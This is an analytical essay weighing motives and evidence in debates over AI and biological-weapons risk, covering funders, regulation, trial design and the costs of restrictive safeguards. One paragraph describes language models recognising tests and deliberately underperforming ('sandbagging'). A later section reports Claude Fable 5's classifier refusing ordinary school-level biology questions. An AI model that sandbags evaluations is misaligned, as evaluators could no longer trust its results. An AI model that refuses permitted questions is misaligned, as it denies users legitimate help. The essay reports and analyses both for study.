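Outsiders who cannot check a claim have to decide how far to trust whoever makes it. Many warnings about AI and biological weapons come from companies that sell AI, while many reassurances come from companies and investors who would lose money if governments acted on the warnings. Each side accuses the other of arguing for its own profit.

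### The case against the companies that warn

A company that warns the public its model could help someone cause a pandemic is also telling investors that the model is extraordinarily capable. In the September 2026 essay that Portside republished, Jetelina asked whether talk of catastrophe was "a ploy to hype AI powers ahead of an IPO valuation" (an IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public). She didn't know, and guessed that the truth was somewhere in the middle. She was referring more to predictions of human extinction than to biological risk.

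Hype is a poor explanation for the biological warnings in particular. The knowledge that makes a model dangerous also makes it useful for developing drugs, so a company could advertise that use without mentioning pandemics. A developer that finds its model dangerous also has to pay for safeguards and turn some customers away, which gives it a commercial reason to find the model safe. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the people building AI voice the same fears in private. This is only modest evidence that they are sincere, because their private remarks still reached a news site.

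The charge of regulatory capture, in which a company or industry bends regulation to its own advantage, is more serious. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the Trump administration, accuses Anthropic of it. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he thinks Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that only it can easily meet, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open-source models. Yann LeCun made a similar charge in 2023, when he was Meta's AI chief. He wrote that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying", Futurism reported. He repeated the charge after Anthropic described a cyberattack that AI had carried out almost unaided. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports that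 he accused such companies of using questionable studies to scare politicians into rules that would disadvantage open models.

Compliance costs, one part of the charge, fall more heavily on small companies. Active Site's trial with novices cost $1.9 million, which is about 0.01% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 19% for a start-up that takes in $10 million. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, applied this reasoning in 2023 to a Senate plan to license advanced AI. She told Politico, for its investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that only "a subset of companies" could cope with licensing, and that it would entrench them.

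Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the research on AI risk, replied that the rules would apply only to the most powerful models, so they would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller developers. That is true of a start-up that stays small, but one that wants to compete with OpenAI has to build a model powerful enough for the rules to cover, and then pay the full cost out of far less revenue.

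Developers who publish a model's parameters cannot comply with a rule that requires them to be able to withdraw or repair the model after release. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies with closed models therefore stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. Amodei's argument suits his company, but he is right that open models are harder to keep safe, because their developers cannot revoke access or update the safeguards.

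Some supporters of open models worry more about control than about price. *Open platforms beat power plays*, an open letter on the education site DeepLearning.AI, complained in 2026 that the US government and Anthropic had both just shown that they could restrict what others do with leading models. It accepted that some of the restrictions on Claude Fable 5 seemed well justified. A reader can share this worry about concentrated power without believing that anyone invented the biological risk.

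### Who pays for the research

The critics also object that a small circle of funders pays for the research. Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In the spring of 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study the risks of advanced AI and $10 million to study biosecurity. It had given CSET, which it funded almost entirely, $97 million in two grants. It also paid for policy fellows in Washington through a separate non-profit. One fellow came straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Blumenthal, who opened the hearing at which Amodei testified.

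The foundation also had ties to the developers. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and a senior member of the foundation's staff sat on the company's board. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, belonged to a trust that helps govern Anthropic, and VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security* reports that he left at the end of 2023. In April 2023 a RAND researcher told members of another philanthropic network that he had shared a licensing plan with about 40 congressional staff. He asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the plan was not yet final.

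Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights, summed up the network's message to lawmakers as "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you". 1a3orn, whose review of one policy paper's citations found no good evidence on biological risk, complained in *Propaganda or Science* that Open Philanthropy had funded almost all the bad papers. The foundation's money also reached SecureBio, according to a comment by one of its staff. SecureBio is behind the virology test, the 2026 study of beginners on computers and the re-examination of the novice trial. Much of the best evidence for the risk therefore comes from one organisation in this network.

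However, some of the organisations Open Philanthropy funded published work that supports the sceptical case, which is evidence that it was not buying conclusions. Eight months after the larger grant, RAND published the study in which teams with chatbots wrote plans no better than teams with only the internet. At CSET, Batalis wrote that novices and experts could already cause biological harm without AI. 1a3orn cited with approval a paper arguing that knowledge is not the main obstacle to a weapon, and its author was based at an Oxford institute that Open Philanthropy had also funded. An employee of another organisation the foundation supports, commenting on 1a3orn's post, could remember the foundation asking for only one project, which was unrelated.

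A funder that doesn't dictate results can still shape a field by choosing which people and questions to support. The same commenter suspected that researchers were drawn to whatever "things look juicy to the AI safety community". If so, ten reports from people who share an outlook and a funder are weaker evidence than ten independent reports, even if every author is honest.

The foundation now calls itself Coefficient Giving, and Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, describes it as the most influential institution around effective altruism because "it has the money". RAND discloses the foundation's support. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, list it among their funders, with the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Pew Charitable Trusts and several others. They state that donors have no influence over the findings, a claim outsiders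 can't verify. The findings are mixed. Many of the language models tested scored around 80% when asked which biological design tool suited a given function. They did worse when the question described a realistic project, and most could not operate the tools with perfect consistency.

Industry money attracts less suspicion than philanthropic money. A reader of *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that the journalist who exposed Open Philanthropy's network treated corporate lobbying as normal.

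### What the companies asked governments to do

Altman urged Congress to license companies that develop advanced AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of models costing more than $100 million to train write and follow safety plans. OpenAI opposed it and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Meta and Google also opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. The next year Anthropic endorsed a lighter successor, SB 53, which became law.

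OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 counts against the theory of regulatory capture, because a company that wanted rules only rich firms could afford to follow would have had good reason to welcome the bill. Anthropic's support fits the theory, but a company that sincerely feared its own products would also have supported the bill, so this does not show which explanation is right.

The argument moved to open models in July 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the best American systems. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter asking the US government not to restrict open-weight AI. Anthropic did not sign. Amodei said he had "never advocated" a ban and denied that he was protecting his business from competitors.

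Anthropic did want something short of a ban. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) lists tighter export controls on chips, action against large-scale copying of models, and compulsory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models. The firm found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but thought that restricting access might favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated actors. Whether compulsory testing amounts to a ban depends on what happens to a model that fails, since an open-weight developer can't make up for the failure by promising to monitor its users.

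### The June 2026 letter on synthetic DNA

A month earlier, the leading AI companies had agreed on a different request. On 4 June 2026 Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI joined scientists, former officials and DNA manufacturers in a letter asking legislators to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders and customers and keep records. They wanted the law to cover makers of synthesis machines too. NSCEB (2026), the US commission on biotechnology, counted 69 signatories. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, names the organisers as the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank, and the Institute for Progress. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had already proposed similar checks.

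AI companies gave up very little by signing, because most of the work would fall on another industry. Developers of both closed and open models also gain, because if DNA companies stop dangerous orders, there is less pressure to restrict what a model may say or who may download it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, signed alongside Amodei, although their companies soon took different sides over open models.

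Eight executives from three DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience, Ansa Biotechnologies and ATUM, also signed the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Twist and Ansa belong to an industry body that has promoted voluntary checks since 2009, so a law would cost such companies little while imposing the same expense on rivals who skip the checks. Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking this kind of advantage. Quartz (2026) reports objections that compliance could burden smaller companies and that deciding which sequences are dangerous is subjective.

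Supporters of the law say it would prevent capture. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, argue that free screening software has cut the cost of complying and that a uniform rule would put every provider on the same footing. They cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefit for each £1 spent. That ratio must depend on the analysts' estimate of how likely an attack was, so it cannot be used as evidence that attacks are likely.

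The letter was more restrained about AI than some of its coverage. According to the headline on Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, AI "is making it too easy to design and create bioweapons". The signatories called the evidence on present threats "genuinely mixed" and saw "a real possibility" that barriers of knowledge would erode. They added that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", which helps explain why people with different views signed. They include Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, Endy, who thinks chatbots have so far added little risk, and Relman, who found one chilling. The letter is therefore good evidence that the signatories agree about checking DNA orders, but not that they agree on how much danger AI adds.

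### What the doubters stand to gain

The companies that defended open models in July have commercial reasons to do so. Nvidia sells the chips that run them. When LeCun warned that regulation would hand AI to a few companies, his employer was investing heavily in its own open models, as The Decoder's *Meta AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* noted. Reflection AI judged that its open-weight model Beam made no material difference to the biological threat, and it could not have comfortably released Beam if it had found the opposite. Sacks, who accuses Anthropic of profiting from fear, belongs to an industry that invests in start-ups, which strict rules could make less valuable.

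Think tanks that play down the risk also have donors. ITIF, which announced in 2024 that experts had made an "about-face" on AI and biological threats, receives money from technology companies. That doesn't make its argument wrong, just as Open Philanthropy's funding doesn't make RAND's wrong, but a reader who discounts one for its donors should discount the other too.

Weapons specialists have less money at stake, though they are not entirely disinterested. Lentzos and colleagues criticised the hype in a 2024 article sponsored by the US State Department. They suggested that a scientific advisory body within the Biological Weapons Convention might assess the danger, which would give their own field a larger role. People who have spent careers studying tacit knowledge may also be slow to accept that software can replace some of it. These interests are mild, and every expert has some like them.

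Olvera writes that most of the people who understand biological weapons best work in laboratories, government or national security and don't write publicly about them. In her account, this leaves public discussion largely to advocacy groups, whose incentives push them to emphasise worst cases. If she is right, counting opinions in the press will overstate how worried specialists are. Her own sample is also selective, since she interviewed only practitioners who were willing to talk.

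### How much a motive should count

An interest makes a statement less informative because the speaker might have made it anyway. Suppose that a company which profits from warnings would issue one 90% of the time if the danger were large and 60% of the time if it were small. Suppose that a scientist with nothing to gain would warn 90% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second. Under Bayes' rule, a reader who starts out thinking that there is a 20% chance of a large danger (odds of 0.25) should respond very differently to the two warnings:

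company: 0.25 × (0.9 ÷ 0.6) = 0.375, a probability of 27%

scientist: 0.25 × (0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 2.25, a probability of 69%

The figures are invented, but they show that even a self-interested warning should slightly raise the reader's estimate of the danger. It would lower the estimate only if companies warned more often when the danger was small than when it was large, and nobody has shown that they do.

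Motives matter much less for a trial than for testimony. AI companies helped pay for the Active Site trial through the Frontier Model Forum, but their funding does not change how many people completed the core tasks. Advance registration and blind assessment made that count hard to manipulate. Funders can still influence which trials take place, how hard the tasks are and whether anyone publishes a disappointing result. Those are reasons to check the design and look for missing studies, but rejecting the result itself requires finding a fault in the trial.

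When a claim rests on trust, it helps to ask whether the speaker stood to lose by making it. Anthropic probably lost some customers by restricting a wide range of biology questions on Fable 5, so that decision is better evidence of real concern than the company's signature on the DNA letter. On the sceptical side, RAND's 2024 study is more credible for the same reason, because RAND published a reassuring result while taking money from a foundation worried about catastrophe.

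Another test is whether someone's position changed when their interest did. Anthropic was a small company when Clark objected that licensing picked winners, and it was a leader by the time it proposed compulsory testing. The change looks like self-interest, but testing is a lighter burden than licensing, and models had become much better at biology in the meantime, which is a legitimate reason to want more regulation. LeCun kept his views after leaving Meta at the end of 2025, but TechCentral.ie reports that he then founded AMI Labs, which is also committed to open source and raised €1 billion in a day. Because his interest stayed the same, his consistency is weak evidence that his views don't depend on it.

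The most useful check is whether people without the same interest agree, although few people in this field have no interest at all. Inglesby sells no AI, but Open Philanthropy placed one of its first 15 policy fellows at the centre he directs. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn proposed a stricter standard for organisations that use secret evidence to argue for new laws. Under this standard, they would have to be "absolutely above reproach" in their reasoning and funding, and pay trusted opponents to do joint studies with them.

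The superforecasters who predicted the novice trial have the least stake in the answer, because their reputations depend on accuracy. Their predictions about the novices were less wrong than the biologists' predictions. Their estimates of a large human-caused outbreak deserve less confidence, because it could take decades to find out whether they were accurate.

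## Building the strongest case that the risk is underestimated

In 2025 a panel of specialists put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities. Even these figures may be too low, because most of the public evidence comes from trials with novices and written questions about laboratory work, and both may miss part of the danger.

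### Trained people before novices

The two public trials that gave people a language model in a real laboratory, at Active Site and Los Alamos, recruited only people with little or no laboratory experience. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes hands-on studies as rare and notes that earlier ones had at most ten participants. Nobody has published a controlled trial of how much a model helps a trained biologist with laboratory work.

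Trained people can make better use of AI help because they can ask precise questions, notice many wrong answers and carry out good advice. Google and Anthropic asked experts to coax dangerous help out of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. According to Transformer, the models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices, because they flattered users, gave too little detail and showed poor strategic judgement. The written trials in Anthropic's system cards also found large gains for biologists with doctoral-level training.

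Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told 80,000 Hours that the most dangerous boost goes to people in the middle, not to amateurs. An invented example shows why that could be true. Suppose that a model doubles everybody's odds of completing a difficult project:

novice: 5% → 9.5%

partly trained person: 40% → 57%

expert: 90% → 95%

The novice and the expert each gain about five percentage points, while the partly trained person gains 17. The novice was very unlikely to succeed with or without help, and the expert hardly needed it. Real models may not multiply everyone's odds equally, but if they do, the trials so far have tested one of the groups with the least to gain in absolute terms.

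A gain of 17 points would also be easier to detect. A trial would need about 100 partly trained people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, while a trial of novices would need at least 250 per group to detect a doubling from 6.6%. The obstacle is recruiting 200 biologists who can spare several weeks.

The best objection is that trained people have been able to do harm for decades and have almost never tried. As Steph Batalis of CSET told Transformer, "Having the skill set doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon". This objection is strong for individuals but weaker for states, which can order scientists to do work that few would choose.

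Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work on the Soviet programme suggests that a doctorate may not be enough training either. Bad advice can also mislead trained people. In a 2025 study by Kevin Esvelt of MIT, biologists with graduate training predicted the consequences of a kind of organism they did not know well. Those with language models did slightly worse than those without, partly because the models made false statements, but the difference was not statistically significant.

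### Warnings from the autumn of 2026

Two prominent warnings in October drew attention to people and organisations that already have expertise. Ken McCallum described two dangers in a speech that CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* dates to 13 October. One was new pathogens, which would probably require experts. The other was low-skilled attackers becoming more capable, but LBC reports that he said this would happen only if AI companies' guardrails failed to "function as intended".

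McCallum sees secret intelligence, so his opinion deserves more weight than an ordinary commentator's. But he gave no figure, comparison or date, and the head of a security service would probably mention a danger like this whether its probability was one in 50 or one in 5,000. The reassuring phrase "not yet realised" may be the most informative part of his statement, because he was well placed to know if an attack had come close. He also announced a centre to assess threats from AI. CNA reports that its purpose is to "separate the bluster from the realities".

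Filippa Lentzos told the Guardian that AI amplifies existing expertise. According to a Greek account of her remarks, enikos.gr's *MI5*, she considers well-equipped organisations and states the most serious concern today. Her warning is more credible because she criticised the hype about AI and biological weapons in 2024. The two positions are consistent, since AI could make a state laboratory more productive without making anyone more likely to use a weapon. She gave a specialist's judgement about where the danger lies but did not estimate its size.

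The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed more than 100 national security experts and published the results in September. Bettelheim and Owens report that 70% thought AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The figure measures opinion, and it combines people who see a danger now with people who expect one by 2029. The experts thought the chief threat was lower barriers for less-skilled actors and for states, so they did not share the view that novices matter least.

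In *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, Chivers (2026) reports that an unnamed AI-safety expert warned of "a 'Mythos' moment for AI and Bio", referring to the Anthropic model that can find weaknesses in most software. The comparison is loose, because a computer can check within seconds whether a software attack works, while testing a biological design requires physical experiments.

Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI and security, is more careful, saying in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* that nobody knows how fast AI's abilities in biology will advance, "or which actor will try to exploit them first". If he is right, trials should include trained people as well as novices.

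### Tests that miss part of a model's ability

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, language models working alone often beat novices who were using them. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models score 55% to 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test by themselves, while novices with models scored 28%. The novices used older models, but that explains only part of the gap.

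Someone could close much of this gap by building an agent that does not depend on the user to ask good questions. Scaffolding, the software around a model, lets the model use other programs, check its own work and plan over many steps. Chan and colleagues write that scaffolding can raise a system's ability above the model's alone, and that language-model agents have outperformed the median human expert at designing DNA fragments and at laboratory automation tasks. A test of a model in a plain chat window may therefore understate what the same model can do a year later inside better software.

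Testers can also choose participants who are unlikely to show a difference. When Reflection AI compared its open-weight model Beam with Kimi K3, it recruited people with no scientific education and at most an undergraduate degree, and sensibly hid the models' names from them. They wrote a plan for a hypothetical project, and one specialist scored each plan against 14 criteria. People who cannot recognise a good answer are less likely to benefit from the better of two models, so similar scores would be weak evidence of what either model offers a biologist. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

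A model might also do worse on a test because it recognises the test. Transformer reports that models seem increasingly aware of when they are being evaluated, which makes their answers harder to interpret. In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that language models can deliberately underperform, or "sandbag", on tests of dangerous abilities when instructed or trained to. They did not show that any developer's model has done this on a biology test. Evaluators can partly check for sandbagging by training a copy of the model on a few correct answers. If its score rises much more than those examples could explain, it probably already had the ability.

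Sandbagging is the least convincing part of this case. Critics can raise it against any reassuring result, and it has evidently not concealed models' knowledge on the virology test, where they already outscore most expert virologists. By contrast, researchers have measured poor use of the models.

The best objection to the whole argument is that tests can also overstate ability. So far, people who predicted physical results from test scores, including the forecasters of the Active Site trial, have expected too much.

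### Models that nobody can recall

Closed models get safeguards, but open-weight models of similar ability tend to follow. In Reflection's tests, the open-weight model Kimi K3, available by July 2026, scored about 59% on a molecular biology test. The best model in the study of novices working on computers, which used systems from about mid-2025, scored 49% on a test of the same subject. The tests and scoring may differ, but the comparison suggests that open models caught up with the leading closed models in about a year or less.

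If that lag lasts, safeguards on a closed model protect people for only as long as it takes an open equivalent to appear. The 2025 panel's specialists thought that a package of safeguards would cut the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be:

no safeguards: 1 − 0.9875¹⁰ = 11.8%

safeguards for one year: 1 − 0.996 × 0.9875⁹ = 11.1%

safeguards for ten years: 1 − 0.996¹⁰ = 3.9%

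Safeguards that last one year provide less than a tenth of the benefit of safeguards that last ten years. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because the safeguards included checks on DNA orders, which would keep working after an open model appeared. But a developer's good behaviour may still matter less than when somebody else releases a similar model.

Open release also makes weak testing more dangerous, because the developer has to judge in advance the most anyone will ever be able to do with the model, including with scaffolding that does not exist yet.

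Biological design tools are even harder to control, because most are already open. Transformer reports that RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found no correlation between a tool's availability and its potential for misuse, so the more dangerous tools are no harder to obtain than the harmless ones. *Silicon meets DNA* adds that a relatively small model can design new phages if it is adapted with detailed biological data. Agreements among a few large companies would not cover such models.

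However, an open release can be permanent and still add little risk, if language models add little to what people can do in the lab. The lag also gives governments time to require checks on DNA orders and to improve vaccines and disease surveillance. These measures work against attackers using any model, so a year's delay is worth more if governments use it to put them in place.

### Planning and organisation

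Most evaluations test whether a model can guide someone through laboratory work. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that "the operational side of bioweapon development" is less well understood. Some past groups failed partly because of poor planning, and a model that competently handles schedules, purchases and money might help such groups more than one with expertise in virology. Hailey Wingo, a researcher at the treaty-verification non-profit VERTIC, thinks that help with planning could be a bigger near-term risk than help with designing a weapon.

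There is some evidence that terrorists want AI's help. McCallum said that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, although he did not link these cases to biology. RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) describes a 2023 briefing in which Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, told US officials that a chatbot had suggested ideas for both the biology and the planning of an attack. The story shows that a chatbot would discuss these subjects in 2023, but not whether its ideas were good or whether a person with a search engine would have had them anyway.

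The measurements are less alarming. In RAND's 2024 study, chatbots from summer 2023 did not improve the teams' plans. According to an article from the University of Cambridge, the models in RAND's tests gave guidance on planning but no detailed instructions for a weapon. The article concludes that the risk might not be transformative but that AI could still weaken the traditional barriers.

Those chatbots are now three years old, and today's agents can carry out long tasks that the chatbots could only discuss. Researchers could measure the difference safely by giving teams a complicated but harmless project, with several suppliers, a budget and a deadline, and randomly assigning an agent to half of them. The experiment would not test the problems of secrecy and trust that troubled covert programmes, though someone working alone with a capable agent might avoid some of them.

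The best objection is that help with planning makes every kind of attack easier, so it gives nobody a new reason to choose biology. This follows from Olvera's argument about motive. Better planning is also useless without a working biological agent.

### Small chances of enormous losses

A yearly probability does not measure how bad the event would be. Epidemics vary widely in size, and if a few are far worse than the rest, they can account for most of the expected deaths. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

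One simple version assumes that, once an epidemic has killed 100,000 people, the chance that it goes on to kill more than x people is:

(100,000 ÷ x)^α

A smaller α means a heavier tail. The table keeps the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.3% and caps deaths at eight billion.

| α | Share that kill over 100 million | Average deaths per epidemic | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
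| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 600 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 million | 3,700 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 32 | 56 million | 170,000 |

Two forecasters who held the views in the top and bottom rows would both report a probability of 0.3%, even though the expected loss differs almost three-hundredfold between those rows. The heavy-tail argument therefore shows that the probability alone can be a poor summary of the risk, not that the specialists' probability is too low.

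Those who expect a heavy tail argue that people can design worse diseases than evolution has. In 80,000 Hours' *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work* (2026), Moulange says "We can do worse than nature" and points out that engineers make materials much stronger than any found in nature. But engineers test a new material thousands of times, while nobody can test how a new virus spreads among people without releasing it. According to Transformer, experts doubt that even the best virologists could now create a lethal, highly contagious pathogen to order. David Manheim, who has long worked on catastrophic risks, said he was not sure how far away that ability was and found the uncertainty "very, very worrying".

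Researchers have no data from engineered epidemics with which to estimate α, so the choice of row is a judgement. A tiny probability can also look decisive when multiplied by a large enough number of deaths, which is why Thorstad wants strong evidence before accepting claims about extreme outcomes. It is reasonable to take the tail seriously when comparing precautions, but it is not a substitute for evidence that AI makes the extreme cases more likely.

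### If novices never gain much

If novices still fail at the bench with better models and longer trials, the argument about trained people would be unaffected, because it does not depend on novices. It would then be the main reason for concern, so the lack of a bench trial with experts would matter more than it does now.

Weak elicitation would matter only for people with laboratory skills. They might get much more out of a well-built AI agent than they did in written trials, but the large gap between novices and the models they used would no longer suggest much hidden danger. Open weights would still matter, because a trained person whose account a company had closed could use a downloaded model instead. Planning help would matter mainly for groups that already had a working laboratory. The heavy tail would matter mainly for states and skilled teams with design tools, since novices working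 with known biological agents are unlikely to produce the worst outcomes.

The loss of the novices would greatly weaken Amodei's argument that, among millions of people with AI, one will eventually attack. Righetti's model gives an idea of how much. It put the yearly risk at 0.15% without AI and at 1.0% if AI let many more science graduates make a virus. For trained people alone to bring the risk to 1.0%, AI would have to make them nearly seven times as likely to start an epidemic:

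1.0 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 6.7

No published measurement comes close to showing that. But Righetti's model leaves out state programmes, which worry Lentzos most. The novice trials cannot show how large the danger from these programmes is either.

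## Counting the costs of overestimating the risk

Nobody has good measurements of the danger from trained people and state programmes, so the case for precautions against it rests on incomplete evidence. If the danger turns out to be small, the precautions will already have harmed other people. Biologists may lose access to useful tools, governments may spend money on the wrong defences, and fewer people may believe specialists' next warning. The clearest evidence of such harm comes from the filters on one AI model, Claude Fable 5.

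### Filters that stopped ordinary biology questions

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, which are programs that scan conversations for dangerous subjects. When the biology classifier flagged a question, an older, less capable model answered it instead. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and would sometimes catch harmless requests.

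The Verge, a technology news site, tested Fable 5 on school-level biology. According to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI na świecie nie chce mówić o katarze* (2026), a Polish account of the test, the model would not discuss mitochondria, cell membranes, asthma drugs, the causes of hay fever or how mRNA vaccines work, but it did answer questions about DNA and cancer. The older model answered many of the questions that Fable 5 refused, so users often still got an answer, though a worse one. An Anthropic spokeswoman told The Verge that the company had deliberately made the safeguards too conservative so that it could release Fable 5 without further delay.

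Scientists and doctors were among those who complained. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) quotes a post by Derya Unutmaz, a medical doctor whose request for the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research triggered the filter. Unutmaz called the safeguards nonsense and gave up on the model. Such posts show that the filter caught harmless questions, but they are a poor guide to how often this happened, because people share the most absurd refusals. They also don't show whether anyone's research suffered.

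The usual measure of over-blocking is the false-positive rate:

false-positive rate = harmless questions blocked ÷ all harmless questions

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reported that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5* describes this as 85% fewer harmless questions blocked, but Anthropic's figure covers all biology fallbacks, including any that were justified. It is also a relative change, so the false-positive rate can't be worked out from it. An 85% cut would leave a rate of 6% if the filter had blocked 40% of harmless biology questions, and 0.3% if it had blocked 2%. A biologist who uses the model every day would still find a 6% rate a nuisance but would hardly notice 0.3%.

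The figure suggests that most of the original blocks were unnecessary. Within two months Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules, consulted experts and eliminated about six in every seven fallbacks. Unless the company also decided to accept more risk, the blocks it removed had added very little safety.

Even an excellent filter will mostly stop innocent people, because attackers are so rare. Suppose that people ask a million biology questions and ten of them are dangerous. A filter that catches 90% of the dangerous questions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would produce:

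dangerous questions blocked: 10 × 0.9 = 9

harmless questions blocked: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one block in 1,100 would be justified. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why thousands of pointless refusals don't prove that a filter is a mistake. Whether it is one depends on how much harm each pointless refusal does and how much harm the nine justified ones prevent.

A student loses almost nothing by getting an older model's explanation of mitochondria, but a virologist who can't use the best model for months may lose a lot. Anthropic's August update helped virologists least. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company still barred work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. The remaining restrictions therefore fall partly on people whose work would matter most in an epidemic. In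 September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a biology access programme developed with the US government. Hindustan Times describes the change as wider access for vetted life-science professionals. Vetting should help scientists at well-known institutions, but it may help less in places that Anthropic finds hard to check.

Over-blocking also harms the developer. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes customers' requests to different models, who said that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. Perla had a commercial reason to say this, but the reaction is plausible. Some users may also move to worse sources. In July somebody posting as HealthRanger used the complaints about Fable 5 to advertise a free AI service that answered questions about vaccines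 and "natural cures".

### Closing off tools, data and open models

A company can quickly loosen a filter, but restrictions on scientific data and software are harder to undo and affect more researchers. A RAND report published in August 2026 set out nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, including protecting some of the biological tools and datasets that anyone can now download. Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, points out that these tools and data also contribute to some of the most exciting advances in medicine, and that restricting them could slow science.

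Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, told Owens that biological data is freely available because biology is "for discovery and saving lives" and not mainly for war. She proposes tiered access, in which anybody can use most data but only legitimate scientists can use the datasets most open to misuse. This would hinder research far less than closing everything. How much it hinders research depends on how many datasets are restricted, and people who overestimate the risk will restrict too many.

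Scientists in poorer laboratories have the most to lose. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails*, which summarises a feature in Nature, reports a warning that badly designed safeguards could hold back researchers who rely on open software to study and fight disease. Rosetta Commons is a network of laboratories that develops protein-modelling software, so its members have a stake in openness. The summary also reports that many scientists think biological AI helps defenders more than attackers, because the software that could alter a toxin can also help design an antitoxin, a diagnostic test or a treatment. If they are right, restrictions could make people less safe even from biological weapons. The argument is weaker for a surprise attack, since an antitoxin takes time to make and test.

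Pressure against open-weight language models has a similar downside. A hospital that cannot send patients' data to an outside company can run an open model on its own computers, and an academic can study an open model in ways a closed product does not allow. American restrictions would remove some of these benefits without removing the Chinese models people can already download. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* notes that China's AI industry relies more on open models, so safeguards inside the models are harder to enforce there. Restrictions in one country would therefore improve safety less than their supporters might hope, even if the risk is as large as they fear.

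### Giving attackers ideas and losing the public's trust

Warnings can also give someone the idea of using a biological weapon, as Batalis pointed out in 2023. No one has measured this effect, and measuring it would be hard because people rarely record why they chose one weapon over another.

Publicity about the risk does the most harm when the warnings are accurate. If AI makes biological weapons easy to build, publicity points attackers to a method that works. If the warnings exaggerate, publicity may lead some attackers to give up guns and bombs for a project that will probably fail. Such an attempt could still hurt people, and the police and public would have to treat it as serious. But someone who thinks the fear is greatly exaggerated should not also claim that publicity about it will cause many deaths.

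Warnings damage credibility most when they turn out to be wrong. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni, who writes about policy on weapons of mass destruction, begins his response to two new articles with "Here we go again". He recalls a 2005 assessment in which the arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg found that studies of bioterrorism generally relied on spurious statistics and greatly exaggerated the feasibility and consequences of an attack. Having heard two decades of such warnings, Mauroni is reluctant to believe the next one. His scepticism is a reasonable starting point, but he also relies on "the inadequacy of AI-generated products", an argument that weakens as models improve.

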